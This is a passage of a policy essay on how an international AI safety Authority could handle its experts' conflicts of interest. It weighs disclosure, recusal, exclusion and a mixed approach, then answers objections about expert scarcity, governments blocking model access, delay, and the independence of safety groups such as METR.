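| Recusal of all nine | 20, but nine only as witnesses | 11 | 11 | 1 builder, 1 tester |
| Exclusion of all nine | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 builder, 1 tester |
| Mixed approach | 20, but six only as witnesses | 14 | 11 | 1 builder, 3 testers |

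If the Authority relied on disclosure, the committee would lose no expertise, but the nine members with ties would need only two more votes for a majority. They might not vote together, since someone with shares in one developer could welcome a rule that hurt another. But this rule would delay every developer's models, so all six shareholders would have a reason to weaken it. Experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that announcing their shareholdings would prevent this.

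Recusal and exclusion would both leave the same 11 people drafting and voting. With recusal, the other nine members could explain how developers use new models internally and answer questions before leaving. With exclusion, the committee would lose that evidence unless it invited them back as witnesses, but the Authority could give their seats to other experts. If most of the committee's rules affected developers, recusal would require the nine to leave almost every meeting, and replacing them would make more sense.

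In either case, only one of the people writing the rule would have built a large model. That person might be wrong, or might have worked on a different kind of model, and the others probably wouldn't notice.

The mixed approach would treat shares more strictly than grants. The six shareholders would give evidence and leave. The three grant holders would help draft but not vote, which would bring two more testers into the drafting. Letting grant holders draft is a real concession, but it is easier to accept if the grant pays for unrelated work and the researcher could manage without it. The Authority should publish each draft so that others could see what had changed before the vote.

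The committee would still need more people who had built models. If two of the four builders with shares sold them, the Authority could record their former holdings and let both draft and vote. The committee would then have 16 drafters, including three builders, and 13 voters. The Authority could hear the other four shareholders as witnesses and look for replacements. This seems the best option, but it depends on at least some experts being willing to sell shares that may be worth a lot of money.

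### Objections to strict rules

The Authority might not find enough independent experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the pool is small and that many specialists own shares in developers. It would allow exceptions to the usual safeguards if auditors justified and prominently disclosed them. The European Medicines Agency kept its existing members when it tightened its rules, but medicine has far more specialists than AI. The Authority could make exceptions for a fixed period while it trained its own staff, because without a time limit it would have little reason to look for independent experts.

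Developers can also exert influence through their home governments, which most of these rules would do little to prevent. Governments can restrict the evidence too. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that AISI cannot compel companies to share models, and it regained access only after 17 days. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model for testing.

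In that case a government restricted the companies. But a developer that persuaded its own government to block the Authority would have little need for an ally on the drafting committee. The founding treaty could require governments to allow access, and treat a blocked test as insufficient evidence. Other countries could then refuse to let the developer sell the model to their citizens. That would put some pressure on a company that wanted to sell abroad, but much less on one that used the model only in its own laboratories.

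Strict rules would also slow the Authority down, as some WHO staff found with FENSA, and AI could change a great deal while the Authority checked its experts. The Authority could save time by checking a large pool of experts in advance and asking them to update their declarations as soon as anything changed. In an emergency, a smaller committee could issue a temporary rule that expired after 90 days unless the full committee confirmed it. Members of the smaller committee should still declare their interests, because that takes only hours.

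Safety groups can have conflicts of interest too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

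Gyges is right about the lack of authority, which METR could not fix on its own. The charge that METR is not meaningfully independent is harder to judge. Two months after Gyges wrote this, METR published a review suggesting that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, so these ties do not seem to have prevented criticism, though they might have softened it. The Authority's form should therefore ask whether an expert lives with or is in a relationship with someone who works for a developer.

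Some safety groups have the opposite incentive. A group that raises money by warning about AI may find fundraising easier if a test finds a danger. Its funders may also own shares in developers, or want rules that suit a company they support. The Authority should apply the same funding threshold to foundations with large holdings in developers, and require every group that advises it to name its main donors. Otherwise a developer could reasonably complain that the rules covered only one side.

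*Key Institutional Considerations* acknowledges that disclosure and recusal suit financial conflicts better than political or ideological ones, and calls for more research on how evaluators come to be biased. The climate panel does not exclude scientists for their opinions, and the Authority should not exclude people for thinking that AI is very dangerous, or that it is not. It could instead choose people with different backgrounds. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests this for a different body, which would judge whether AI companies can show who has the power to stop their work. Its members would come from AI safety, public health, investment, law and an industry that uses AI. The paper proposes judging members' independence by looking at who can remove them and who pays them.
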